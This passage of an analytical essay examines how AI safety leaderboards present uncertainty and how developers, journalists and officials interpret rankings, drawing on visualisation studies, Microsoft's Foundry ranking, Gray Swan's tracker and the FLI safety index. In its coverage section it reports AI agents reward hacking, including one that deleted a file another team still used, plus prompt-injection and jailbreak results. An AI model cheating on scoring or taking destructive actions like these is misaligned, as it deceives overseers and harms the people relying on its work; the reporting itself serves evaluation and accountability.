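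The margin's large effect is odd, because people could answer by comparing the possible result with the height of the bar. Correll and Gleicher think that having to picture everything on the chart confused people. If so, a table that prints both the score and its margin as numbers may avoid the problem, since readers don't have to move between text and picture. A bar chart with "±1.2 points" in the caption would probably still have it.

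The third experiment is closest to a leaderboard, because 96 people compared two estimates and predicted the winner. They chose the leader 95.4% of the time. The type of chart made no significant difference to their choices, but it did affect how sure they were. When the difference between the two estimates wasn't statistically significant, average confidence was 4.42 out of 7 with bar charts and 4.15 with the other designs. People who saw bar charts also expected slightly bigger wins. These effects are small, and "harmful" is a strong word for them, but an operator loses little by using dots instead of bars.

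Dots may also be easier to read. *The Paradox of Certainty*, a conference abstract, reports that people estimated averages least accurately from bar graphs, partly because many took the middle of the bar for the average instead of its top. Their estimates from dot plots were more accurate, although a dot on its own can make an average look more certain than it is.

The operator has to label any mark that shows uncertainty, whatever its shape, or readers will have to guess what it means. Even visualisation specialists often omit the label. Correll and Gleicher checked 46 visualisation papers that contained charts of averages and found that 36 used error bars, 22 of them with no label.

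### Intervals for averages and for outcomes

Even a correctly labelled interval can mislead if it answers a different question from the reader's. A confidence interval describes only the average. A 95% prediction interval shows the range in which most individual outcomes fall. For a large sample of roughly bell-shaped data:

prediction interval ≈ average ± 1.96 × standard deviation

Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink as researchers collect more data.

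Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested the two with a game in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

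The researchers recruited 2,400 people online and analysed the answers of 1,743, after dropping repeat participants and those who failed an attention check. When the caption matched the chart, the two groups gave very different answers:

| Chart | Estimated chance of winning | Average offer for the special boulder |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals | 86% | 80 Ice Dollars |
| 95% prediction intervals | 67% | 50 Ice Dollars |
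| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 Ice Dollars |

The confidence intervals extended only about a metre on each side, so the chart's axis ran from 99 to 105 metres and the gap looked enormous. The other chart's axis ran from 70 to 130 metres. Adding the missing information to the caption narrowed but didn't eliminate the difference between the groups, which then offered 72 and 54 Ice Dollars.

In a second experiment, with 1,830 people, some saw confidence intervals on the longer axis. They offered 70 Ice Dollars on average, compared with 88 for people who saw the short axis and 52 for those who saw prediction intervals. The longer axis hardly changed people's estimates of the chance of winning. When the true chance of winning with the special boulder rose from 57% to 76%, the average estimate among people who saw confidence intervals rose by only 3 percentage points.

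A reader who sees "Alder is clearly safer than Birch" can make the same mistake as in the boulder game and conclude that Alder will usually behave better. The game isn't an exact analogy for a failure rate, because a single answer either fails or doesn't. The two models had 96 failures between them, so both answered safely on at least 904 of the 1,000 prompts. "About 24 fewer failures per 1,000 prompts" is a better description of what a customer would notice than a pair of intervals that barely overlap.

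The axis can mislead readers just as much. If a bar chart of the failure rates starts at 3% instead of zero, Birch's bar is five times as tall as Alder's, although its failure rate is only 1.7 times as high. An axis from 0% to 100% makes the three models look identical, which would be a serious fault in a chart of severe misuse, where a difference of one percentage point may matter a great deal.

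Which interval to show depends on the decision. An official checking whether one model's failure rate is really lower than another's needs a confidence interval. A buyer predicting how a model will do on a new kind of task needs something closer to a prediction interval, like those Neuhof and Benjamini provide for ranks. Confidence intervals are narrower and more useful for advertising, so operators and developers have a reason to prefer them.

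Prominent averages may also distract readers from the intervals beside them. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested four ways of drawing uncertainty, each with and without the average marked. Marking the average made people slightly more likely to judge by the distance between averages and overlook the uncertainty. The designs that produced the best estimates did not produce the best decisions, so the best chart depends on its purpose. A leaderboard has to show scores, but it doesn't have to print them in large bold type and the intervals in pale grey.

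### Showing outcomes one at a time

Hypothetical outcome plots replace the interval with an animation. Each frame shows one possible outcome for every item, drawn at random according to its probability. Viewers judge how likely one item is to beat another by how often it does so across the frames.

For the invented leaderboard, a computer would repeatedly pick a plausible true failure rate for each model at random, sort the table by those rates and show it for less than half a second. Alder would rank first in about 82% of the frames, Cedar in nearly all the rest, and Birch almost never. A viewer could see that first place is uncertain without knowing what a confidence interval is.

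In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared these three chart types with 288 people recruited online, 96 for each type. The charts showed how much of certain chemicals was in vials of seawater. They asked participants, among other things, how often a vial would contain more of solute B than of solute A.

| Task | Average error, animation | Average error, violin plots | Average error, error bars |
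|---|---|---|---|
| How often B exceeds A (four versions) | 9–13 points | 35–63 points | 38–60 points |
| How often B exceeds both A and C | 14 points | 37 points | 36 points |

Errors of 35 points or more suggest that many people were guessing. Some said B would exceed A less than half the time, although B's average was visibly higher. The animation was no better overall for questions about a single chemical, and it was worse for estimating the average when the values varied a lot.

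The size of the advantage is uncertain. The error bars in this experiment showed the range of individual vials, not confidence intervals, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the error bars on a leaderboard. Hofman and colleagues also tested animations in their second experiment, and these worked about as well as prediction intervals. They suspect the two performed similarly because participants first answered an easy question about the standard boulder, which may have made it obvious that the special boulder's chance had to be above 50%.

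Animations are also hard to reproduce, because newspapers and procurement reports can't print them and a screenshot would show a single random frame. If the main question is which of two models is safer, the operator can print the answer, such as "82% chance that Alder's true failure rate is lower than Cedar's". Hullman, Resnick and Adar accept that showing the answer is always easiest when the question is known in advance. Leaderboard operators usually do know the question in advance, at least for neighbouring models.

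### How much to show and how to word it

Every extra column gives readers more to understand. In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), Ellen Peters and colleagues gave people tables comparing hospitals, then asked them to answer questions and choose a hospital. People understood more and made better choices when the table was simpler and made the important information stand out. People less comfortable with numbers benefited most. It also helped when a higher number always meant better care.

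The hospital experiments favoured showing the most important information, which is an argument against printing everything a statistician might want. A table with scores, standard errors, rank intervals and 12 categories could leave many readers looking only at the top row. It makes more sense to cut a second decimal place than the uncertainty, because whether a difference could be due to chance matters more to most decisions.

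The hospital findings also suggest that success rates are easier to read than failure rates, because a higher number means a better result. However, success rates make good models look alike.

Medical research shows how much such wording can matter. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues described the results of surgery and radiation for lung cancer to 238 patients, 424 radiologists and 491 graduate students. Surgery carried a greater risk of immediate death but offered better long-term prospects. Participants found surgery considerably more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living rather than the chance of dying, and the wording affected radiologists as much as the others.

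Two models compared on one scale rank in the same order whether the leaderboard reports how often they are safe or how often they fail. The wording probably has more effect on whether readers find a model acceptable. A manager might approve a chatbot that is "96% safe" and hesitate over one that "fails on 36 of every 1,000 harmful requests". Failure counts are the better default for a safety leaderboard because readers need to worry about failures. Adding "lower is better" to the column heading prevents much of the confusion about whether a high number is good.

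### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Jessica Hullman surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers for *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2020). Most agreed that uncertainty was important, but few showed it often. Some did not know how to calculate it, and others worried that it would overwhelm readers, blur the message or make the data look questionable.

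Showing the uncertainty in a figure seems to damage readers' trust less than feared. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. Those who read about the uncertainty noticed it, but they trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of this drop came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

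An operator can therefore print "3.6% (2.4% to 4.8%)" without much fear of losing credibility. A vague footnote saying that results may vary is riskier and less useful. However, the evidence is about single facts, while a leaderboard ranks models. Readers who want to know which model is safest may be less forgiving if several are tied.

Even published researchers misread error bars, so the worry about confusing readers has more support. This is a reason to state the conclusion in plain words, such as "too close to call". Leaving out the uncertainty doesn't help, because readers who see only a ranking are at least as confused about which differences are real and don't realize it.

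### Showing ties

Statisticians made similar complaints about league tables of schools and hospitals long before AI leaderboards existed. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued in 1996 that such tables should always show their uncertainty, and that ranks are especially unreliable because a small change in score can move an institution many places. The data cannot determine a precise rank for most schools and hospitals in the middle of a table.

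One response is to group entries that the data can't separate, as Xu and colleagues do with their tiers. This suits readers who want a quick answer and keeps them from reading much into the gap between third and fourth place. But the experiments on round numbers suggest that people exaggerate the difference between 10th and 11th place even when no border is marked. A printed line between tier one and tier two will probably have at least as strong an effect, even when the models on either side are almost identical.

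An operator can also keep the individual rows and state the comparison in words. Correll and Gleicher note that the Associated Press has advised journalists to say a candidate is leading only if the lead is more than twice the poll's margin of error. The rule suits polls, where one candidate's gain is usually the other's loss, but it is too strict for AI models that are tested separately. Alder leads Birch by 2.4 points, and twice Birch's margin is 2.9, so a journalist who followed the rule would fail to report a lead that the data support. An operator can do better by testing whether each pair of models differs and printing the result.

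### What is known about readers of AI leaderboards

No published experiment seems to have shown different groups of readers the same AI leaderboard in different layouts. The closest work asks people how they use leaderboards. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed computer scientists about rankings of language models, asking, for instance, whether they had ever chosen a lower-ranked model over a higher-ranked one, and whether a reviewer had ever questioned why they didn't use a top-ranked model. Such interviews can reveal why people rely on rankings, but people may not know how much a table's layout affects them.

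Jung and colleagues came closer to testing a display, with an interface that let ten practitioners reweight Arena's results. They did not compare it with an ordinary leaderboard shown to a separate group, so the effect of the layout remains unknown.

The findings from other fields apply here to different degrees. Those on order and cut-offs come from real, high-stakes decisions by students, economists and managers, so software buyers are probably affected too, though the sizes of the effects could easily differ. Students can easily apply to several colleges, so a higher rank only has to lead them to add one to their list. A company that replaces its AI model may have to rewrite software, and it can run its own tests first.

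The findings on charts come mostly from people paid small sums online to judge things they had no stake in. Developers know more statistics than the average participant, but expertise offers limited protection. Researchers made basic mistakes in the 2005 and Dutch surveys, and medical professionals, data scientists and professors made sizable overestimates in later experiments with charts of scientific results. The evidence is weakest on trust, because nobody has shown that readers react to uncertainty about an AI company's product as they do to uncertainty about immigration figures.

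A leaderboard operator could easily test some effects of layout by showing half its visitors a numbered ranking and the other half the same models with rank intervals, then asking everyone which model they would choose and how sure they are. A site as busy as Arena would probably have enough answers within days.

### Two layouts for the invented models

The invented results can fill a plain ranking of the kind many readers will recognise:

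| Rank | Invented model | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | 96.4 |
| 2 | Cedar | 95.6 |
| 3 | Birch | 94.0 |

Or the operator can show the same test like this:

| Invented model | Possible ranks | Failures per 1,000 prompts (95% interval) | Severe-misuse failures per 100 prompts | Overall comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1–2 | 36 (24–48) | 6 | Fewer failures than Birch |
| Cedar | 1–3 | 44 (31–57) | 3 | Too close to call with either |
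| Birch | 2–3 | 60 (45–75) | 1 | More failures than Alder |

Most readers of the first table would conclude that Alder is the safest model and Birch the least safe. They would probably be too confident that Alder beats Cedar, because the table gives no sign of uncertainty. The scores look so similar that readers would rely mostly on the rank column, which makes the gap between Alder and Cedar look equal to the gap between Cedar and Birch, although the second is twice as large. Some readers might also decide that all three models are safe enough, because every score is above 90. None could learn from the table that Birch had the fewest severe failures.

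The second table would probably change readers' confidence more than their choice. In the election experiment, nearly everyone picked the leader whichever chart they saw, and Alder is still in the top row here, so a reader who has to name one model from the overall results would still tend to name Alder. But fewer readers would say that Alder had beaten Cedar, and a buyer who already uses Cedar would have less reason to switch. The last column should stop readers from treating Alder and Birch as tied just because their intervals overlap.

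The severe-misuse column is the most likely to change a decision, since a reader who fears weapons more than insults may now prefer Birch. It could also cause a new mistake, because six failures against one looks decisive but could be luck, and the table shows no uncertainty interval for those figures. Adding one would make the table more accurate but harder to read. An operator with room for only one more item should put "too few prompts to separate the models" under the column's heading, because readers who would skip an interval may still read a sentence.

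## What developers, journalists and officials conclude from a ranking

Careful table design helps only the people who see the table. Many buyers instead see a safety ranking as one column in an online catalogue, and other people hear about it from a journalist or politician who has already decided what it means. Researchers know little about what any of these people then do. Most of the evidence is about what people say or write, which is easier to observe than what they believe.

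### How eight researchers choose models

*The Trust Paradox*, published in May 2026, is the closest look at how people use AI leaderboards, and it is based on eight interviews. A researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada interviewed five doctoral students, two postdocs and a master's student in computer science, some of whom he already knew. Three worked on natural language processing, the field that produced language models, and the others worked in areas such as privacy and user-focused software design.

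The paper mainly concludes that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide. One compared a ranking to "a prior to somehow limit my search space". Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one said these accounted for 90% of their use. Once participants had a model that was good enough, they tended to keep it.

The details support a weaker conclusion, because five of the eight interviewees had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study and only three described using one to narrow their choices. Those three can fairly be described as distrusting leaderboards while still using them. The interviewer also showed everyone examples of leaderboards based on votes and on fixed tests, so they may have formed some of their opinions during the interview, including their unanimous preference for vote-based rankings. Those rankings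 would serve them badly if they wanted to know about rare or serious harm.

Rankings can still affect people who don't trust them. All three language researchers said that reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the best available models, so a high rank can determine which models the researchers test. A colleague who recommends a model may also have found it on a leaderboard. If that happens often, rankings influence even people who say they follow their peers, but nobody has traced such recommendations to their source.

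Seven participants wanted leaderboards to show prices, five wanted separate scores for each kind of task, and four wanted to know who the voters were. One person from outside language research could not tell what the difference between 68% and 72% on MMLU would mean, which is a good argument for describing results in words.

A sample of eight academics, recruited through one university and its contacts, can't show how companies choose models. A student can switch models in an afternoon, but a company may first need approval from its legal department. The paper says companies often rely on rankings, but it gives no survey figures. No public survey seems to have measured how many companies consult safety rankings or how many have chosen a different model because of one.

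### A safety ranking in a shop

Microsoft sells access to AI models through an online catalogue, Foundry, and has ranked them there by safety since June 2025. Customers can sort the models by quality, safety, cost or speed, see bar charts of the top ten, and then open a model's page and deploy it. Because customers see the ranking so close to when they buy, it could easily influence which model they choose.

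The safety score comes from HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that HELM Safety also uses. Microsoft explains in its documentation that it sends the requests without any attack techniques and turns off its own content filters. It publishes the result as an "attack success rate", so a customer could reasonably take a low rate to mean that a model resists jailbreaks, which this test doesn't measure.

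The score also doesn't penalize over-refusal. A model that refused everything would show up in the quality column, but one that is merely too cautious might not. One of the three groups of requests behind the score concerns copyrighted material such as song lyrics, which probably matters little to a hospital choosing a model. Xinran Zhang found that failure rates depended more on the judge's instructions in the copyright category than in any other.

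Customers may expect more or less from the score depending on which of Microsoft's pages they read. The launch announcement, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025), contains both a strong claim and a warning. Microsoft's training course *Select models using benchmarks* makes the strongest claim.

| Where a customer reads about it | What Microsoft tells them |
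|---|---|
| Launch announcement, near the top | The ranking highlights "the safest models" and is especially valuable in fields such as healthcare, education and finance |
| Launch announcement, further down | HarmBench covers a limited set of topics, and benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate real-world safety |
| Documentation of the method | A lower attack success rate means a safer model |
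| Instructions for using the catalogue | A higher safety score means better performance |
| Training course | Safety metrics "ensure models don't generate harmful, biased, or inappropriate content" |

The claim in the last row is wrong, because a test can detect harmful answers but can't prevent them. The third and fourth rows may both be right if Microsoft converts the failure rate into an index before displaying it. But a customer who reads only the method page and then sees an unlabelled number could choose the worst model instead of the best.

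A separate ranking in the catalogue shows how much each model knows about biological, chemical and cyber threats, so a higher accuracy score means more dangerous knowledge. Customers who are used to looking for the highest accuracy could mistake a high score for a good one here too.

The filters are off, so the result overstates the risk to a customer who leaves them on. Microsoft also gives priority to models it sells directly, so a model's absence from the table is not evidence that it is unsafe.

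The catalogue has one very good feature, a chart that plots quality against safety. It lets customers set a minimum level of safety and pick the highest-quality model above it, without combining the two into a single score. Microsoft also advises customers to test models on their own data. All this shows what Microsoft encourages customers to conclude. To learn what they actually conclude, the company could hide the safety column from a random half of visitors and compare which models the two groups deploy.

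### Gray Swan's tracker in the news

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The front page gives no overall safety score. Under each featured benchmark, Gray Swan states what the number means, how many models it covers and whether lower is better.

The early coverage concentrated on reward hacking, in which an agent fools the scoring system instead of doing its task properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

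| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Faisal's headline has some basis. InternetUA's Ukrainian report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), has nearly the same headline. But both headlines present a result about particular models as one about companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. A buyer who remembered only the company names could choose the wrong model. The full headline of Cawley's *A model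 that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) avoids this by referring to the two companies' "newest models".

According to Whitehead's headline, open models fared worst on the tracker as a whole, but the two worst models on reward hacking were closed. The headline better fits the benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test and that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, did very badly.

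Whether open models are worse therefore depends on the benchmark and on whether one compares averages or worst cases. Leaving out an overall score avoids an arbitrary choice of weights, but others can still make one. A journalist who needs a one-line summary will pick a benchmark or form a general impression, and readers won't know how the journalist reached that summary.

A news story can also change the units of the figures it reports. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but there were 25 scenarios, so the share would have to be a multiple of 4%. Gray Swan's figure is the share of runs, averaged over the scenarios. This error does little harm, but Faisal's statement that attackers succeeded against Nemotron "in 94.3% of 15 attempts" is a bigger problem. That isn't a whole number of attempts, so the figure probably means that 94.3% of attacks succeeded at least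 once in 15 tries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only about 17% per try would produce that result.

Faisal's article is otherwise careful. It gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, points out that the models rank in a different order on prompt injection, and says that a low cheating rate is "no safety certificate". It also reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to developers, and that it is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, which readers should know because the ranking includes Nvidia's models.

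Another story about cheating shows how much a headline depends on what the writer counts. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported the results under the headline *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The headline is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if one model had cheated once and another constantly. It would also fit Gray Swan's results, because the lowest rate among the 20 models was above zero. "Every model cheats" and "OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less" are both fair summaries of Gray Swan's table. The first makes a reader more worried about AI agents in general, while the second suggests that buying the right one solves most of the problem.

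### Grades for companies in the news

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is harder to report correctly because it grades companies on many things at once. Each reviewer gives letter grades in up to six areas, from risk assessment to governance, and decides how much each indicator within an area counts. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades.

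Model leaderboards affect these company grades. Four of the 37 indicators are results on safety benchmarks, including HELM Safety. The institute also chose which companies to grade for safety partly by using Arena's rankings, which reflect ordinary users' preferences among chatbots.

The institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed or how firmly the data support the order. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87, and one slightly different grade could reverse their order.

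The final step, turning scores into letters, affects the headlines most. Each letter has a number in the American grading system, such as 2.7 for a B− and 2.3 for a C+. The grades in the institute's table match a rule of always rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade would change six of the nine:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
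| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Two of the most widely repeated findings were that no company did better than a C+ and that three failed. With the other rounding rule, the best grade would be a B− and only Mistral would fail. Neither rule is wrong, and a score of 2.66 out of 4.3 is mediocre with either letter. But a reader who sees only letters may think the gap between passing and failing is large, when xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points. The institute's own report is inconsistent about the letters, giving OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

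Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index well, explaining both what it measures and why someone might dispute it. The article said the grades rely largely on public documents, named panel members who share significant concerns about advanced AI, and noted that the institute has long campaigned on the subject. It also included Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

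Krishan called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, but he also reported that both of his interviewees warned against concluding that nationality explains the grades. The top four companies are American and the Chinese ones rank lower, but xAI, which is also American, scored close to DeepSeek.

Press coverage treated earlier editions similarly. The headline of Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025) calls the December 2025 edition an "existential safety index", although existential safety was only one of its areas. *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) quotes the institute as saying that practices fall short of "emerging global standards", which suggests rules that are still taking shape. The headline omits "emerging", so the companies seem to be breaking established rules.

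The table below compares nine of these reports, three by their full text and six by their headlines, which are all that many readers see.

| Report | Scope | Uncertainty | Company or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, article | Kept | Partly, through the panel's views and Mistral's objection | Kept |
| Krishan, article | Widened to "safest AI company in the world" | Partly, through the caution about countries | Kept |
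| Faisal, article | Kept | Kept for one model | Merged in the headline, separate in the text |
| Cawley, headline | Kept | None | Kept |
| InternetUA, headline | Kept | None | Merged |
| Whitehead, headline | Widened from particular tests to safety | None | Kept |
| Constantin, headline | Kept | None | Kept |
| Kulp, headline | Narrowed to existential safety | None | Kept |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, headline | Kept, but with a stronger standard | None | Kept |

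These nine examples aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often the press makes each mistake. They also don't show what readers believed afterwards. But they suggest that an operator could make accurate headlines easier to write by providing a press kit with one ready-made sentence that names the models, the behaviour and the margin of error. For reward hacking, it might read: "Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 4% of test runs, with a plausible range of 1% to 8%."

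### What officials have done with comparative tests

A senior American official drew a sweeping conclusion from an evaluation published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre within NIST. The evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted.

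Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. His conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the tests covered only one foreign company, DeepSeek. They did not include Mistral's French models, for example, or establish whether DeepSeek's results came from its nationality, its budget or its priorities. A headline about "OpenAI and Anthropic agents" overgeneralizes in much the same way, but about companies instead of countries. Still, gaps this large are not due to chance, and a company with sensitive data would be right to take them seriously.

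The US government has also restricted particular models, apparently because it judged their capabilities dangerous rather than because of their place in a safety ranking. In 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that it could assess the model's capabilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

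A public safety ranking could have given the opposite impression. In FAR.AI's July test, Claude Fable 5 was one of two models for which the testers found no universal jailbreak. A very capable model can have strong safeguards and still worry a government if they might fail, so a high rank for safeguards won't necessarily reassure an official whose main concern is capability. The AI Act's rule on systemic risk reflects the same concern, since it relies on benchmarks of what models can do.

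Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much public rankings matter to officials. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models but decided not to release it. So developers and researchers can't check whether it compares models with each other or with a fixed standard.

The best count of official responses is in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and testing organisations had published since March 2023. They picked out 211 findings of possible safety hazards in identifiable models or developers. Policymakers had taken up 40 of these in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

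That is one finding in five, more attention than most research receives, but it rarely led to binding requirements for developers. The count covers all kinds of evaluations, most of which don't produce rankings, and it can't include private influence. FAR.AI's proposal that governments require a minimum standard of safeguards in procurement is plausible, but there seems to be no public record of a government buying or rejecting a model because of its position on a safety leaderboard.

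### How a ranking changed business regulation

Rankings in other fields have influenced governments. From the 2000s until 2020, the World Bank published Doing Business, an index that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The bank had no authority over those regulations, but *The Power of Ranking* (Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, 2019) argues that the index gave it considerable influence.

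Their statistical analysis indicates that governments changed their regulations in response to being publicly ranked, and some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to improve their position. An experiment with American portfolio managers tested whether rankings affect investors' views. They also studied India, where several ministries worked for years to raise the country's position in the index, and the government set up a similar ranking of its own states. India climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

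No single part of this evidence is conclusive, because governments that want investment may reform with or without a ranking. But the different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and officials who design a programme around an index are clearly responding to it.

The index measured the rules for a standard type of company in a country's largest city, or in two cities in the biggest countries, so a government could rise in the ranking through rule changes that most businesses would never notice. In 2021 the World Bank ended the index after investigators found irregularities in the data. One set of data changes, made after pressure from within the bank, had lifted China from 85th place to 78th.

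A safety leaderboard may have less influence than Doing Business did. Doing Business dominated its field, as Doshi and colleagues emphasise, so a government that ranked badly couldn't easily point to a rival index. AI developers have many rankings to choose from and can publicise whichever suits them. But a developer can retrain a model much faster than a parliament can change a law, so if one leaderboard did become dominant, developers could respond quickly, with good or bad results.

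### How the ranked adapt

The classic study of these responses is *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007), which examined how American law schools reacted to the U.S. News rankings. Reactivity means that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Espeland and Sauder identified two ways this happens. A ranking can be self-fulfilling, because people treat a school according to its rank and so help to make the rank accurate. It also reduces many different qualities to one number, which directs attention to what the number includes.

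| Response | Observed among law schools | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ranks affect later ones | Past ranks influenced the reputation surveys that feed into new rankings | Plausible where experts give the grades, since they may remember earlier editions |
| Money moves to what counts | Schools gave more scholarships to applicants with high test scores | Plausible, for example through extra training on the harms that leaderboards test |
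| Gaming | Some schools gave graduates temporary jobs so that they counted as employed | Observed on Chatbot Arena with Llama 4, plausible on safety leaderboards |

Extra training against the harms that a leaderboard tests is an improvement if those harms matter and the training also works on requests outside the test. Adapting to a ranking is damaging when it takes developers' time away from harms that no leaderboard covers, or when it raises a score without changing the model's behaviour.

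Both kinds of improvement can raise a company's grade. The Future of Life Institute's website lists steps companies can take to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would probably reduce risk, such as its advice that OpenAI assess the dangers of internal use before a model is widely used within the company, rather than afterwards. Others mainly require a document, such as a published safety framework. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, so a company could gain credit for a policy it doesn't follow. A published policy is still useful because employees and journalists can hold the company to it.

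Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that participation by more than half of them "shows that they care". Five of the nine companies took part, compared with almost none at first. xAI, which had taken part before, did not respond this time. The companies that took part may well care, but answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so doing so could raise their scores.

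### Whether publicity gets weaknesses fixed

The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants its index to counter commercial pressure by creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Comparing the latest scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives a rough idea of what has changed:

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
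| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

Six of the seven companies improved, as supporters of the index would hope, but the institute also added indicators and a new reviewer during that time. New laws in Europe and the United States gave companies another reason to publish safety frameworks, and the institute itself links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines. It also found that the four highest-ranked companies weakened or dropped promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds over the same period, so any reputational pressure was not strong enough to make them keep those promises.

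Casper and his colleagues looked for public responses to 179 individual findings that met their criteria for significant risk, and found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of them, or 86%. A response counted only if the company announced a measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. This test is strict, because a company that quietly fixed a problem would be counted as not responding. The other 25 findings show that developers sometimes act on outside tests and say so, although they might have fixed some of those problems anyway.

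The Belfer Center report compares AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where established bodies oversee companies. It recommends formal procedures that would require AI companies to respond to serious findings and let others verify the fixes. A leaderboard operator can't compel anyone to respond, but it could publish the developer's reply beside each serious failure, along with the date of the next test. Gray Swan already keeps a public log of changes to its results and could record there whether a retest found an improvement.

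Stronger evidence that publicity prompts companies to improve their products comes from an older kind of AI, commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit that named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates on darker-skinned women 18 to 30 percentage points lower.

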